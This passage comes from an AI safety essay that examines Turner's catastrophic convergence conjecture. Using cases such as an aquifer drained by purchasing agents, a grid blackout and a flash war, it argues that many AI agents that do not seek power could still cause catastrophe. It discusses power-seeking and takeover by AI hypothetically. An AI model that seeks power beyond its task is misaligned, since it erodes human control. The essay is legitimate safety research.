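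This is true, but it conflates two ways an agent can gain power. An agent seeks power when it acts to gain or keep control that its job does not include. People give an agent power when they grant it permissions, connect it to equipment or come to depend on its decisions. The two differ in who makes the choice, and so in whose behavior we would have to change to prevent it. Training an agent not to seek power does not stop a manager from giving it too many permissions.

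Turner's conjecture is about the power that agents seek. He writes that when a catastrophic policy is optimal, it tends to be optimal because of power-seeking drives. An assistant that already has permission to shut down software did not choose its plan to gain power. The assistants in Case A have no desire for power, so removing such desires would change nothing.

Removing some of the access that people gave the agents would make more difference, though not in every case:

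| Case | Would giving the agents less access prevent the harm? |
|---|---|
| A: misread notice | Yes, because an assistant that cannot shut down software can only report the notice |
| B: cascade | Partly, because people might make many of the same decisions, but more slowly |
| C: aquifer | No, because farms and factories could buy the same water themselves |
| D: useless backups | No, because the agents need only the programs they were asked to write |
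| Flash war | Yes, unless officers have orders to retaliate anyway |

Power given to the agents therefore explains some of these disasters but not all. In Case C, the better explanation is that each user gains from drawing more water while everyone shares the harm.

Discussing his method for limiting power, Turner suggested that if an agent already has a lot of power and nothing catastrophic has happened, its continued existence makes little difference, and that the danger comes from a change in who has power. This makes sense for an agent that would have used its power against us by now if it wanted to, but less sense for one that might make a mistake. A missile detector can control weapons for thirty years without incident and then raise a false alarm. Its record shows that it is not aiming to start a war, but is much weaker evidence of how it will react to a signal it has never seen.

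Governments have long treated this as a separate danger when it comes from people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* quotes a definition of insider risk that covers anyone who uses authorised access to harm national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". A clerk who carelessly leaves a vault open can do as much damage as one who plans a theft, but an organisation that screened only for ambition would miss the careless one. Neither clerk needs more access than the job provides.

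### When people or firms seek the power

Another way to resist premise 3 is to attribute the power-seeking to states or firms, even if no AI sought power. In the flash war, the two states built their weapons to gain or keep power over each other. The firms in Critch's Production Web want to outgrow their rivals.

Human ambition among the causes would not save the strict reading of the conjecture, which concerns power-seeking by an AI. If a country's leaders build a dangerous weapon and connect it to a faulty detector that starts a war, their ambition is part of the cause, but an AI with different goals would not have prevented the war. The exception is a firm made up of AI agents that is itself an agent and seeks control, because the firm is then an AI system that seeks power.

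One could widen the conjecture to cover power-seeking by anyone. That version would explain the flash war quite well, but not Case A, where the offices only want help with their paperwork, or Case C, where the farms want water for their crops and would leave their neighbours alone if there were enough. Its practical lesson would also differ, since the remedy for rivalry between states is a treaty rather than a better-trained model.

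Any real population of a million agents would probably include some that seek power. The catastrophe would still refute the conjecture if their power-seeking made no difference to the outcome. In the earlier example, the grid has 1,000 megawatts (MW) in reserve and 100,000 agents each switch on 20 kilowatts (kW). Even if 1,000 of those agents were switching on their equipment as part of a plan to gain control of the grid, the other 99,000 would need 1,980 MW without them, and the grid would still fail.

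If only 50,500 agents switch on, including the same 1,000 power-seekers, the load is 1,010 MW. Removing the power-seekers lowers it to 990 MW and prevents the blackout, but removing any other 1,000 agents would work just as well. The agents' total electricity use explains the blackout, and their reasons for using it add nothing to the explanation. Premise 3 is therefore true of more than the pure cases, in which every agent is innocent.

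### What each reading can survive

Whether the conjecture is false now depends on premise 4, and so on how strong the conjecture is.

If the conjecture is read as a tendency, premise 4 is wrong, because a claim about what usually happens allows exceptions. Turner and colleagues likewise describe their mathematics, which inspired the conjecture, as a theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies. Turner also sets aside structural risk, the kind of risk that a crowd of narrow agents creates.

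Some of the cases also do not bear on the tendency reading for another reason. In Case C, the aquifer runs dry whatever any one agent does, so no agent has a catastrophic policy whose appeal needs explaining. A single far-sighted AI that bought all the water for the thousand clients would face all the consequences of overuse, so it would have a good reason to keep a reserve against drought. The disaster comes from dividing the decision among a thousand buyers, whose goals can be exactly the same as the single AI's.

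Turner once noted that catastrophes seem to come in two sorts. The AI's goal rewards the catastrophe either directly, as an "evil" goal would, or indirectly, through the power the AI gains. He added that another researcher had opposing intuitions. Case C fits neither sort, because no agent's goal rewards the outcome. Agents that all misread a notice don't benefit from the result either.

Still, Turner makes a broader judgement in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, where he explains "tend to have" as meaning that, realistically, power-seeking incentives are the reason we are worrying about catastrophe. Evidence about crowds of agents bears on that judgement. If joint failures turned out to be a likelier route to catastrophe, Turner could be right about single agents and still have pointed people to the smaller danger. The evidence so far does not show that joint failures are likelier.

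The strict reading is false if premises 1 to 3 are true, though Turner's own example of a mismanaged power grid is already a problem for it with only one misaligned agent. Having many agents adds a difficulty that matters more in practice, because an engineer might find the fault in the grid AI by examining it but would find nothing wrong with a purchasing agent in Case C.

The bolder wording that a reader of the post recommended, and that Turner has also used, falls between the tendency reading and the strict one. It leaves out "tend to", so a single misaligned agent whose optimal policy was catastrophic for a reason other than power-seeking would refute it. But it still concerns optimal policies, and the assistants in Case A aren't following one when they misread the notice, so they don't refute it. Neither do the buyers in Case C.

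### True by definition?

None of the cases refutes the outcome reading, which is that every such catastrophe is a loss of human power. If the aquifers run dry and payments never resume, people lose power even though nobody gains it.

The conjecture survives so easily mainly because of how its terms are defined. If people want many different things and a catastrophe leaves them unable to get them, they have lost power almost by definition. The outcome reading adds only that humans cannot lose what they care about while remaining able to achieve most other goals. Turner argues for this when he says that human values are less fragile than they look. Someone could deny it, but no fact about AI agents would prove it wrong.

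People can lose power because there is less of it in total or because AI systems take a larger share. In a passage that Turner quotes in support of the conjecture, the researcher Jessica Taylor distinguishes whether anyone will be able to use the resources of space from how power is divided between humans and AI systems. A severe nuclear winter might prevent everyone from using those resources, while an AI takeover would leave AI systems in control of them. Taylor expects that keeping the balance of power in favour of humans is most of the alignment problem. That may be right, but the balance can favour humans even when total power falls to almost nothing, as in the worst version of Case B, where humans hold all the power that is left.

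The outcome reading therefore does not support the inference that an AI which seeks no power is safe. Every bankruptcy is a loss of money, but a firm can go bankrupt even if its staff never steal. Similarly, even if every catastrophe is a loss of human power, people may lose that power through an accident or overuse.

Turner's proposal for AI systems that do not gain power needs catastrophic optimal policies to be always due to power-seeking, so that an agent with no incentive to seek power has none. This reasoning is valid for one agent if the conjecture is worded without "tend to", but with those words it shows only that the usual reason for catastrophe is gone. Extending it to a population also requires that policies that are harmless individually remain harmless together, and the aquifer example shows that they may not.

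### One route closed and another left open

Even for a single agent, Turner gave only 85% credence to the claim that an idealised version of his method prevents catastrophe, assuming the conjecture is true. He gave the conjecture itself 70%, which implies a probability of about 60% that both are true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the coming century the chance of catastrophe is 10% from power-seeking AI and 1% from the joint effects of agents that seek no power. If developers could ensure that no agent ever sought power, they would remove nearly all of the total risk. The possibility of a counterexample to the conjecture is therefore no reason to stop working on preventing power-seeking.

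The remaining 1% risk might grow, however. Firms and governments would have good reason to trust agents that never seek power, and might give them control of more services, with fewer supervisors. If that raised the risk from joint failures to 3%, the world would still be much safer than before, but all of the remaining risk would come from failures that tests of individual agents don't detect.

Agents that seek no power make joint failures easier to stop because they accept correction, and Turner's own method relies on this. But accepting correction helps less when the harm comes too fast, or when people would go on doing the same thing without the agents.

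Turner accepts that his method would probably not let an agent secure the whole future on its own, because stopping dangerous AI systems requires power. Stopping a thousand buyers from draining an aquifer also requires power, because somebody has to meter the wells and cut off users who take too much. If no agent may take that authority for itself, people must do the job or deliberately give an agent the authority to do it. Preventing such a catastrophe may therefore involve giving an AI system power that makes its mistakes more dangerous.

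### A version that both sides could accept

The conjecture could be restated in two sentences:

*If a capable AI agent has a misaligned but not malevolent goal, and its best plan for achieving that goal would be catastrophic, the usual reason is that the plan gains or keeps power. When many AI agents act in the same world, a catastrophe could also come from the combined effects of their actions, even if none of them seeks power.*

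The first sentence still addresses Turner's question of why an agent with no ill will towards people would have a reason to ruin them. Somebody could refute it by finding a broad class of ordinary goals whose best plans were catastrophic for some reason other than power-seeking. The second sentence covers the structural risk that he left out. Neither depends on how likely such catastrophes are, so people with very different forecasts could accept both.

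Developers who accepted the restatement would need to test populations as well as individual agents. Turner's criterion for a single AI could serve as a starting point. He calls an AI non-obstructive, for some set of goals, if people could achieve each of those goals at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off. We could ask the same question about a million agents at once. Testing each agent separately would not answer it, because the other agents would already be running during each test.

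It is better to compare the outcome with a world where the agents were never given the job than with one where they are suddenly switched off. A city that has forgotten how to schedule its own food deliveries would be worse off as soon as it switched its agents off, so even very harmful agents would pass the second test. In Case C, the farms might have drained the aquifer without agents too, in which case the agents made little difference. That seems right, since the fault lies in how the users share the water.

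Several people would still object to the restatement. Someone who thinks groups of agents readily become agents themselves would say the second sentence covers very few cases, because a group capable of ruining humanity would almost certainly have goals of its own. Thorstad could accept the first sentence, which is conditional, but would reject any suggestion that trained agents are likely to have such plans. Carlsmith might agree that the second sentence describes a possible outcome but doubt that people would fail to correct agents that allow correction. Someone who thinks extreme suffering can be catastrophic even when the survivors keep their power would object to Turner's definition of catastrophe, which the restatement leaves unchanged.

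Critch would probably find the phrase "combined effects" too focused on agents, because in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* he wants people to look at the competition that drives them. The phrase would lead an engineer to add up what the agents do, but it leaves out why firms keep deploying more of them and why another buyer takes the water when one agent stops. Christiano would object from the other side, because he thinks well-aligned agents would warn their owners and help them agree on a limit. If the agents failed to prevent a catastrophe, he would see that mostly as evidence that they were not well aligned.
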